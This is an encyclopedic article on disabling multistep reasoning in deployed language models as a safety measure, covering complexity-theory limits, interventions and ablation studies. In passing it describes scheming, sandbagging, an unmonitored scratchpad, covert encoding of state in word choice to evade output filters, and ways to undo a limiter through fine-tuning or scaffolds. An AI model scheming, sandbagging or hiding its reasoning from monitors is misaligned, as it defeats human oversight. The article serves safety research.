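# Disabling reasoning in deployed language models as a safety control

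## What it means to disable reasoning in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use such models for chat, translation and programming, and increasingly as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Disabling reasoning is a proposed safety measure in which a developer would remove or suppress a model's ability to reason and plan over many steps, leave its fluent language intact, and deploy the weakened version instead of the full one. The deployed model should be less able to do harm.

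Disabling reasoning is a capability limiter, meaning a change to a model, or to the software that serves it, that aims to make the model unable to do something. Refusal training instead teaches a model to decline harmful requests that it may still be able to carry out. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between alignment, which depends on context, and capability control, which sets limits that hold in any context. Someone who presents a dangerous request as a classroom exercise may get past a refusal, but this won't help them if the model cannot do the work.

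Disabling reasoning is meant to stop a model from doing multistep reasoning, which means reaching an answer through intermediate results that each depend on earlier ones. For example, a user might give an agent access to one machine on a company's network and tell it to reach the payroll database. The agent has to find out which other machines it can contact, spot a weakness in one of them, use that to obtain a password, and work out where the password is valid. The limited model should make no progress on this task, but if a user pastes in a three-page letter from a landlord and asks for a five-sentence summary in Spanish, it should do about as well as before.

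Companies already limit some capabilities of their models, but almost no study tests this broader proposal as a whole, so the evidence comes from work on its parts.

### Why target reasoning

The case for disabling reasoning starts from the observation that the most harmful things a model could do seem to need many dependent steps, whereas summarising, translating and drafting seem to need fewer. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks for them to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, real attacks chain together dozens of steps across many machines, and an attack on the institute's simulated corporate network takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The post estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete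 them. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours for an expert and also describes a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

An obvious remedy for other technical misuse, such as help in making a weapon, is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a model that has lost a dangerous fact may use its general reasoning to rebuild it from the harmless facts that remain. To address this, they propose controls on the whole system, such as filters around the model. A reasoning limiter would instead target the model's ability to rebuild the fact.

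The proposal also bears on models that pursue goals of their own. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, and complex multistep plans are part of their definition. They break the risk into a product:

$$P(\text{harm from scheming}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

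Training a model to have good goals works on the middle factor, while a reasoning limiter works on the first. If the first is close to zero, the other two hardly matter. Balesni and colleagues call this argument "Scheming Inability", and one of their examples is a model deployed so that it cannot produce intermediate outputs. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter measure in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They expect long-term planning agents to have an incentive to deceive people and escape control, doubt that testing would reveal it, and propose a ban on building sufficiently capable ones. A reasoning limiter is a milder version of this idea, since the developer may still build the capable model but deploys only a version that cannot plan.

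Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, think it likely that many of the most severe risks require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They still consider it an open question whether dangerous actions generally require such reasoning, because some take little, and models will be able to take more of these actions as people trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. Balesni and colleagues also warn that a person or another AI system could fine-tune a model to carry out a plan that the model could never have devised itself. Some harmful requests also depend more on recall than on inference. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish the knowledge a model retrieves from the reasoning it then does. A limiter aimed at the reasoning may leave the retrieval unchanged.

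Even the language abilities considered harmless involve some reasoning. Writing fluent text takes some planning, and summarizing a contract well takes an inference or two if clause 14 cancels clause 3.

### Three targets under one word

"Reasoning" covers at least three things here, and a measure that removes one of them need not remove the others.

The most visible is the chain of thought, meaning reasoning that a model writes out as text before or within its answer. Many recent models have a thinking mode, a setting in which they write a separate chain of thought before they answer. Silent reasoning is multistep reasoning that happens inside the network and never appears as text. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe both with one notation. Given a question $x$, the model $\pi$ first generates intermediate steps $z_1$ to $z_M$, and then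 an answer $a$ that depends on the question and the steps:

$$z_{1:M} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:M})$$

Reasoning is explicit when a model writes out its intermediate steps as text, and implicit when those steps stay in the network's internal states. If asked which currency people use in the country where the Colosseum stands, a model can write "The Colosseum is in Italy, and Italy uses the euro", or just "The euro". The short answer does not show whether the network first identified the country as Italy or had memorised the link between the Colosseum and the euro.

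That ambiguity also affects measurement. Yang and colleagues treat a model's accuracy when it answers immediately as its knowledge, and count as reasoning only the accuracy it gains by writing out steps. They therefore count any silent reasoning as knowledge.

Planning is choosing what to do now to reach a goal several steps later. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the classical way, as finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state under given constraints. The paper also distinguishes two planning abilities. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, and the second is judging whether a goal is reachable and what any route to it must pass through. A limiter could damage one of these abilities without damaging the other.

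Planning also occurs within a single sentence. If the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "grab it", a model that plans chooses "rabbit" early and writes the second line to lead to it, while a model that improvises writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) apply a causal test for the difference in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. To count as planning, the network must represent the later word at an earlier point, and suppressing that representation must both remove the word and change the words before it.

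In practice, a model can have one of these abilities without the others. When a developer switches off thinking mode, the separate chain of thought stops, but the silent reasoning remains, and the model may write its steps in the ordinary answer instead. A model with little silent reasoning could still work through many problems by writing everything down. Planning can also move outside the model into a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, stores results and feeds them back. If the scaffold keeps the goal and the list of finished steps, the model only has to supply the next one.

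The distinction between written and silent reasoning also matters for oversight. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for scheming in agents, has separate categories for scheming that appears only in the written reasoning and scheming that appears only in the agent's actions. Korbak and colleagues want automated monitors to read chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour. Removing the written text while leaving the silent reasoning would remove what these monitors read and some of the danger, and nobody can assume in advance how much of each would be lost.

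### How a language model computes

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

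Each token position has a vector that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Attention heads and feed-forward neurons do most of this computation. An attention head brings information from earlier positions to the current one. For example, it can carry information about the subject of a sentence to the position where the verb must agree with it. A feed-forward neuron works on one position at a time. It responds to a pattern in the stream and adds its own vector in proportion to how strongly it responds.

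While the model computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. As Korbak and colleagues explain, it can return to the earlier layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back in, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. The chain of thought then serves as working memory, but each token holds little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, compared with about 40,960 bits for an internal state of 2,560 numbers.

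Each component's computation depends on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with pretraining on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to a reward more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models produce long, useful chains of thought.

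Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a cheap substitute, in which the original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and the training adjusts only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. This reduction makes fine-tuning feasible for small groups and individuals, including any who want to undo a safety measure.

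Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a sharp rise after an intervention suggests that the intervention damaged the model's language ability.

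Perplexity is only a proxy for fluency, the ability to produce grammatical, coherent text regardless of the quality of the reasoning behind it. *CausalDetox* (2026), a paper on reducing toxic language, reports perplexity alongside a separate fluency score, for which raters judge an output's linguistic quality and ignore its content. A model could score well on both measures even if almost all its answers were wrong.

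### Ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is to switch off thinking mode, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) calls this the model's "CoT-OFF" state.

Ablation deletes or neutralises chosen parts of the network to see what the model can no longer do. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, removed neurons that it had associated with reasoning. Steering leaves those parts in place and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. If $v$ is a direction in the residual stream associated with reasoning, the steered model continues from $h - \alpha v$ instead of the original activation $h$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

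Unlearning is further training that aims to remove knowledge or a skill from a trained model. It uses a forget set, the data the model should forget, and a retain set, the data on which the model must still perform well.

A developer can also try to avoid training the skill into the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does this for unwanted knowledge by filtering the pretraining text token by token. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a variant, GRAM, that adds neurons to every layer, grouped by sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates only the virology group, which the developer can later delete. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

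These last methods are harder to apply to reasoning than to knowledge. Text about virology is fairly easy to recognise, but dependent inference appears in recipes, detective stories, legal judgments and bug reports. Siddiqui and colleagues note that data-based control must identify nearly all of the examples that give rise to a capability. Removing all such examples for reasoning would probably leave little text to train on. A developer could more easily skip the reinforcement learning that trains long chains of thought, but the model would keep whatever reasoning it had learned in pretraining.

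### Four requirements

A reasoning limiter has to meet four requirements, and success on one says little about the rest.

If reasoning is disabled selectively, the model should still write, summarise and translate well while it fails at long chains of dependent steps. However, Anthropic cautions that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, and reasoning is a strong candidate to be one of them.

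Depth means that the ability is gone rather than hidden. Siddiqui and colleagues call these outcomes removal and suppression, and observe that results on current benchmarks often don't show which one has occurred. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Testers therefore need elicitation, which uses prompting, tools or training to bring out the most a model can do. What a limited model can still do under elicitation is its residual capability. For elicitation, Balesni and colleagues recommend the best available scaffolds, repeated correction of the model's mistakes and, where possible, fine-tuning on correct examples. They add that testers must rule out sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose.

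Durability means that the ability stays gone. The main threat is relearning, the recovery of a removed ability through later fine-tuning. Durability overlaps with depth, because an ability that returns after a handful of examples was probably never fully removed. But a model can pass every test at release and still regain the ability a month later, when a customer with no bad intent trains it on worked solutions.

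Usefulness means that the product is still worth deploying, which selectivity alone does not guarantee. Few people may buy a model that has perfect grammar but cannot debug a program or rearrange a travel itinerary. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* argues that interventions on core capabilities tend to be less targeted than those closer to the harm, though severe enough harm can justify a less targeted one. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* describes a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. The tradeoff is steep for reasoning because few capabilities are more general. A developer could soften it by keeping the full model available to vetted users.

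### Hosted and open-weight models

How hard these requirements are to meet depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the developer runs the model on its own servers, and users only send requests and receive outputs. Users cannot access a steering vector or turn thinking mode back on if the developer has locked it. They can still ask for step-by-step answers, try thousands of prompts, or build a scaffold that feeds the model one small step at a time, so depth under elicitation is the main test. Durability also becomes important if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

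Many agents can write notes to a file and read them later, so turning off the chain of thought but leaving the notes file removes only part of the agent's working memory. Balesni and colleagues count an unmonitored scratchpad as a place where a model could scheme unseen.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A user can delete the steering code, restore thinking mode, strip out the filters and train a low-rank adapter in private, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Only changes to the weights can count as protection, and they have to withstand deliberate fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence in this setting. They accept that an attacker with unlimited resources may recover the capability, since requiring more resources still keeps it from most realistic attackers.

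Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights can run it as if it were an open-weight model, without the developer's serving software. A developer that limits reasoning only through that software therefore also depends on keeping the weights secure.

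## Theoretical limits on a model that cannot reason in steps

Theorists have proved a limit on what a transformer can compute when it must answer without writing any intermediate steps. The limit holds for any choice of weights, so neither clever prompting nor fine-tuning can raise it. This is stronger evidence than testing can provide, because no test can rule out that a better prompt would have worked.

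### The ceiling on a single pass

A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers. Information only moves forward during a pass, so the number of layers limits the longest chain of dependent operations. A longer prompt adds operations, but they run in parallel. According to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), the total computation for a prompt of $t$ tokens can grow with $t^2$, while the longest chain stays proportional to the number of layers, $L$.

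Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input length $n$ grows and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single layer. TC0 is roughly the set of problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. Despite these restrictions, it includes multiplying and sorting numbers.

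Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass of a transformer can only solve problems in TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) lists the assumptions: the number of layers is fixed, the context length is at most polynomial in $n$, and the network computes with numbers of about $\log n$ bits. Theorists need some limit on precision because a single number with unlimited digits could store an entire computation. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the model stays inside TC0 even with far more precision than anyone could use in practice. If the number of bits is constant, the model is limited to AC0, a weaker class whose circuits have no majority gates.

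Transformers have this limit because so much of their computation runs in parallel. That parallelism also made them successful, because it makes them fast to train on huge datasets. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any architecture that scales as well to have similar limits. Rival state-space models such as Mamba have the same limit, according to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026).

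### How written steps lift the ceiling

A model reads back what it writes, so a model that writes 500 tokens makes 500 passes, and each pass can build on the earlier ones. The longest possible chain of dependent operations therefore grows with the length of the text.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng and colleagues gave an early proof that a transformer of fixed depth can solve two school math problems, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, if it writes out the steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes such problems as otherwise intractable for a fixed-depth model.

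Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking back at the tokens that hold the gate's inputs. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) builds on this result.

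In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal asked how much a model gains from a given number of steps. The table combines their results with the upper limit for a single pass and the case of unlimited steps.

| Written steps, for an input of length $n$ | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most L, the problems solvable with very little memory |
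| Proportional to $n$ | At least every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one reading |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The proofs use generated text as working memory. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the field, the transformer typically simulates a simpler machine one step at a time, and the tokens it generates record the machine's state and the contents of its memory.

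### A worked example with five items

Suppose five items start in the order A B C D E, and a prompt lists a series of moves. Each move is either "swap", which exchanges the first two items, or "rotate", which takes the last item to the front. Together, these moves can produce all 120 possible orders. The model has to give the order after the final move.

A model that may write can note the order after each move:

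| Move | Order written down |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1. Swap | B A C D E |
| 2. Rotate | E B A C D |
| 3. Rotate | D E B A C |
| 4. Swap | E D B A C |
| 5. Rotate | C E D B A |
| 6. Swap | E C D B A |
| 7. Rotate | A E C D B |
| 8. Rotate | B A E C D |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one move. The work per line stays the same however long the list gets, so a model that can reliably write one line can write a thousand, with occasional errors.

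Without writing out intermediate steps, the network has to compute the result of the eight moves, B A E C D, in one forward pass. It doesn't have to apply the moves in order, because it can combine neighbouring moves before computing the arrangement they will act on. Each entry in the next table shows what a block of moves would do to A B C D E.

| Round | Blocks of moves | Effect of each block |
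|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | EBACD, AEBCD, AEBCD, DEABC |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | EDBAC, CDAEB |
| 3 | 1–8 | BAECD |

For instance, moves 3 and 4 together keep the first item in place and move the last item to second. Moves 1 and 2 produce EBACD, and applying the combined effect of moves 3 and 4 to it gives EDBAC, which matches the fourth line of the written version.

This method takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and doubling the length of the list adds only one more round. But each round uses some of the network's layers, and the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more layers than the network has. The network could instead memorise the answer to every possible list. There are 256 possible lists of eight moves and more than a trillion of 40, so the network's size would have to grow exponentially with the length of the list.

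Some versions of the puzzle have a shortcut. With two items and only swaps, the network only has to check whether the number of swaps is even, which TC0 circuits can do. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for five items. Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-item problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$ and whose gates take two inputs each. NC1 contains all of TC0, and most theorists believe it contains more.

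### The part that rests on a conjecture

Researchers have proved that a single pass stays inside TC0, but nobody has proved that the five-item problem lies outside it. That would follow if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes as widely believed but unproven. If the classes are equal, some transformer design of fixed depth might be able to track the five items through a list of any length.

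*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, still listed it as an open question in August 2026 whether TC0 and NC1 differ. According to the entry, threshold circuits of depth $d$ need at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ connections between gates, with $c \approx 2.41$, to decide whether the number of 1s among $n$ input bits is even. At depth 5 that is about $n^{1.012}$, barely more than one connection per input. Proving a bound of the same form for every $c$ above 1, for one of the hardest problems in NC1, would show that the two classes differ.

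AI systems proved major results in complexity theory in 2026, but they apparently have not settled whether TC0 and NC1 differ. As of October 7, none of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) had a title about TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof offers no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

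Someone relying on this theoretical limit for safety could reasonably accept the conjecture. The assumptions that the model writes nothing and that the problem is long are weaker.

### Filler tokens, extra layers and loops

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as dots, that a model produces before its answer instead of reasoning steps. Five hundred dots give the network 500 more positions at which to compute, which may help with problems that split into many parallel parts. However, each dot is the same whatever the network computed at that position, so it carries no result back to the first layer. The theorem in *Ceiling of a Task* covers contexts of any polynomial length, so a model that writes only filler tokens before its answer stays inside TC0.

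Adding layers extends what a model can do without written steps. If the number of layers can grow with $\log n$, the method of combining neighbours works for lists of any length. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* has a similar result for questions built out of smaller questions. A transformer of constant depth needs a chain of thought to answer them, and $n$ tokens are enough. A transformer of logarithmic depth can answer them without written steps.

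A looped transformer gains depth without adding weights by passing its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. This is a form of latent reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* reviews two results from 2025. Saunshi and colleagues showed that a looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with the same number of iterations. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that when both get only a logarithmic number of iterations, looped transformers can do strictly more. The limits on a model that cannot reason in steps therefore hold only while the developer controls the number of loops. Turning off the written chain of thought in a looped model might reduce its reasoning very little.

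These theorems all describe the best possible weights, which training may not find. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports testing small transformers on the five-item problem. On lists of 40 moves, a length within the training range, models with two and six layers gave fully correct answers at most 14.4% of the time, even though combining neighbouring moves would take only six rounds. A looped model that ran once per move reached 68.2%, but scored zero at 1,000 moves. It had enough depth for the task but had not learned an exact method. Results from small models trained on one puzzle are weak evidence about frontier models, but they show that a model's actual limit can be well below the theoretical one.

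### What follows for a limiter

The limit on what a model can compute in one forward pass would be a strong guarantee for a model that can return only one token, such as one that sorts messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". Even an attacker with the weights could not make a single pass exceed that limit. But the attacker could let the model write more tokens, so the limit provides little protection for an open-weight model.

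A hosted model that must still write fluently has a similar problem. A five-sentence summary in Spanish takes more than a hundred tokens, with a forward pass for each. A model allowed to write that much can also write intermediate results, such as "after move 4 the order is E D B A C", and the limit on models that cannot reason in steps then no longer applies. Turning off thinking mode does not change this, because the theorems apply whether the steps appear in a separate chain of thought or in an ordinary answer.

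The developer could also filter the output to block visible working, but the model's notes can be very small. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) points out that five items have 120 possible orders, so 7 bits can store any one of them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a single token holds about twice that. In principle, a model could store the whole order by choosing between two near-synonyms in each of seven sentences. The theorems do not establish whether any model does this without training. To maintain the theoretical limit through length alone, a developer would have to cap answers at a small, fixed number of tokens, which would rule out most of the writing that the proposal is meant to preserve.

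Even a strict cap fails if users can call the model repeatedly. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* describes the procedure for a long chain of rearrangements. A program splits the chain into short chunks and gives the model the first one. It then sends each later chunk together with the order that resulted from the previous one, so the model doesn't have to remember anything between calls. With chunks of four moves, a chain of 40 takes ten calls, and each call needs only a one-word answer from a list of 120 code words. How many calls real tasks need, and how errors add up across them, would have to be measured.

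Agents get much of this help without anyone building it. In the payroll example, the agent receives text listing the reachable machines when it scans the network, and text of the server's response when it tries a password. The environment computes many of the intermediate results and writes them into the context, so a single pass may only have to choose the next command.

The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model fails. For any fixed maximum length, some network is deep enough to solve the five-item problem. If each round of combining neighbours took two layers, a 60-layer network could do 30 rounds, enough for a billion moves. By comparison, the simulated corporate attack that AISI uses has 32 steps.

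An attack is a different kind of problem from a shuffle. The shortcut for shuffles works because a block of moves has only 120 possible effects, so the network can summarise the block before it knows the starting order. Tracing a program that keeps changing a large memory can't be summarised so compactly. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues' results concern inherently serial problems of this sort. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that a model that writes nothing would need a number of layers proportional to the number of steps in such a problem. A ban on written steps could therefore start to limit the model after a few dozen steps instead of a billion, provided that no scaffold or tool supplies the missing memory.

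## Experiments that ablate neurons, attention heads and weight directions

A developer that cannot limit reasoning by controlling what the model writes could try to remove it from the network itself. This would be easiest if reasoning and language occupied separate parts of the model. The human brain has such a division. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere can severely impair language while leaving formal reasoning intact. Researchers look for similar divisions in language models by ablating neurons, attention heads or directions in the weight matrices.

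### How attribution patching and ablation work

A large model has over a million neurons, so researchers first need an estimate of which ones a task depends on. Attribution patching provides one. It starts from a minimal pair, meaning two prompts that differ in one detail and call for different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" should continue with "is". The method has four steps:

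1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation just before the verb.
2. Choose a measure of success, $\mathcal{L}$. Here it is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
3. Calculate the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ for each neuron, which is how much the preference for "are" would change if that neuron's activation rose slightly.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activations.

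$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{keys}} - z_i^{\text{key}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its attribution score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron scores zero if it has no influence on the verb or if its activation is the same in both prompts. Researchers add up each neuron's scores over many pairs of prompts and rank the neurons by total.

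Measuring each neuron's effect exactly would require swapping one neuron's activation at a time and rerunning the model. One of the models that Han and colleagues studied has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, so it would need about 1.8 million runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates can be poor because a gradient describes only small changes. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) use a refined version that calculates the gradient at several points between the two prompts in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*

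Ablation then tests whether the highest-ranked neurons affect the model's output. Zero ablation sets their activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a body of text. Counterfactual ablation gives each neuron the activation it would have had on the other prompt, so the neuron carries the signal for "key" while the rest of the network processes "keys".

The choice of replacement value strongly affects the result. Activations are rarely exactly zero, so a model may fail after zero ablation because its later layers receive unfamiliar input, even if the neuron had little to do with the task. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even rounding these off can ruin a model. Counterfactual ablation keeps the activations realistic but also supplies evidence for the wrong answer.

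### Reasoning neurons in six large models

Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six open-weight models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four domains by the brain network thought to handle them in people. Eight tasks tested language, such as verb agreement, and 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs). Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

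For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks' neurons averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. The researchers then ablated one task's neurons while the model performed a different task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

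| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. The most encouraging result for a reasoning limiter is that ablating neurons selected for the three kinds of reasoning lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points on average.

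Shared vocabulary does not seem to explain the result. Grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts recovered the four domains much less accurately than grouping them by their neurons. Han and colleagues also ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that fails almost all the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The finer specialisation therefore seems to depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

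These tasks are much simpler than the reasoning a limiter would target. In each one, the model only had to predict a short answer, such as the result of "132 - 129 =", without a long written chain of reasoning. The harder ones require a few steps that the model doesn't write out, such as tracing a program that computes $y$ from $x$ and then $z$ from $y$. The models also kept much of their ability. They had averaged about 85% on formal reasoning, so they were still right more than half of the time after losing 32 points.

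The 32-point loss also came from counterfactual ablation, which a developer could not use in a product, because it needs a second version of every user's prompt with a different correct answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with methods that don't need a second prompt:

| Ablation of formal-reasoning neurons | Loss on formal reasoning | Loss in other domains |
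|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 6.2 | 0.7 |

The damage was still about ten times larger inside the domain, but a loss of six to eight points would hardly limit the model. A developer could ablate more neurons to do more damage, but the ablation would be less selective. In the same model, counterfactual ablation of the top 0.05% of neurons reduced performance by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 outside it, averaged over all four domains. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points.

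One example comes closer to the proposal's goal. The researchers set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero and asked the model to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. It answered in grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. When they zeroed the language neurons instead, the model got the physics right but its grammar broke down. This is a single question, so it illustrates selective damage but doesn't show how reliably the method produces it.

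### Whether language has a region of its own

If all of a model's language ability lay in one region, a developer could leave that region intact and ablate components elsewhere. Hanna and colleagues looked for such a region in five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. They compared tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement and plurals, with functional tasks, in which the model uses language to reason, recall a fact or keep track of a situation.

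For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that can perform the task while the rest of the network carries activations from a corrupted prompt. They scored each circuit's faithfulness as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\emptyset}}{m - m_{\emptyset}}$$

where $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_{\emptyset}$ is its performance on the corrupted prompt, and $m_C$ is its performance when only the circuit receives the correct activations. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85, which for most tasks was a few percent of the model's connections or less.

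The circuits for any two tasks overlapped little. Two circuits for the form of language typically shared 15% of their combined connections, while a form circuit and a functional circuit typically shared 11%. Hanna and colleagues therefore found no single language region.

Running each circuit on the other tasks did reveal a division between form and functional tasks. Form circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other form tasks, and functional circuits had a median of 0.14 on other functional tasks. On tasks of the opposite type, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. A clustering analysis also put all the form tasks in a group of their own.

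This is weak evidence for a separation, because even a related circuit recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance. The functional tasks also included recalling capital cities, so they don't isolate reasoning. Developers have no compact language module to protect. Verb agreement may survive an edit that damages plurals, so each skill needs its own test. Every circuit also used the feed-forward block of every layer, so removing a whole block could impair all of the tasks.

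### Attention heads that choose the next step

Two experiments on attention heads are more relevant to the proposal because they used written chains of reasoning. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave models lists of facts and rules, such as "A is true" and "If K, C then J", and asked whether a conclusion followed. The models wrote out one inference at a time, following worked examples in the prompt. At each step a model had to choose a known fact, decide whether it needed another, and choose a rule to apply. The models were least certain when making these choices, and most of the other tokens were predictable.

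The researchers searched for the attention heads responsible for each choice, using pairs of prompts that called for different choices. They copied one head's activation from the correct run into the corrupted run and measured how much this restored the probability of the right token. A few heads had large effects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single head restored more than 30 percentage points of probability when the model had to choose a rule.

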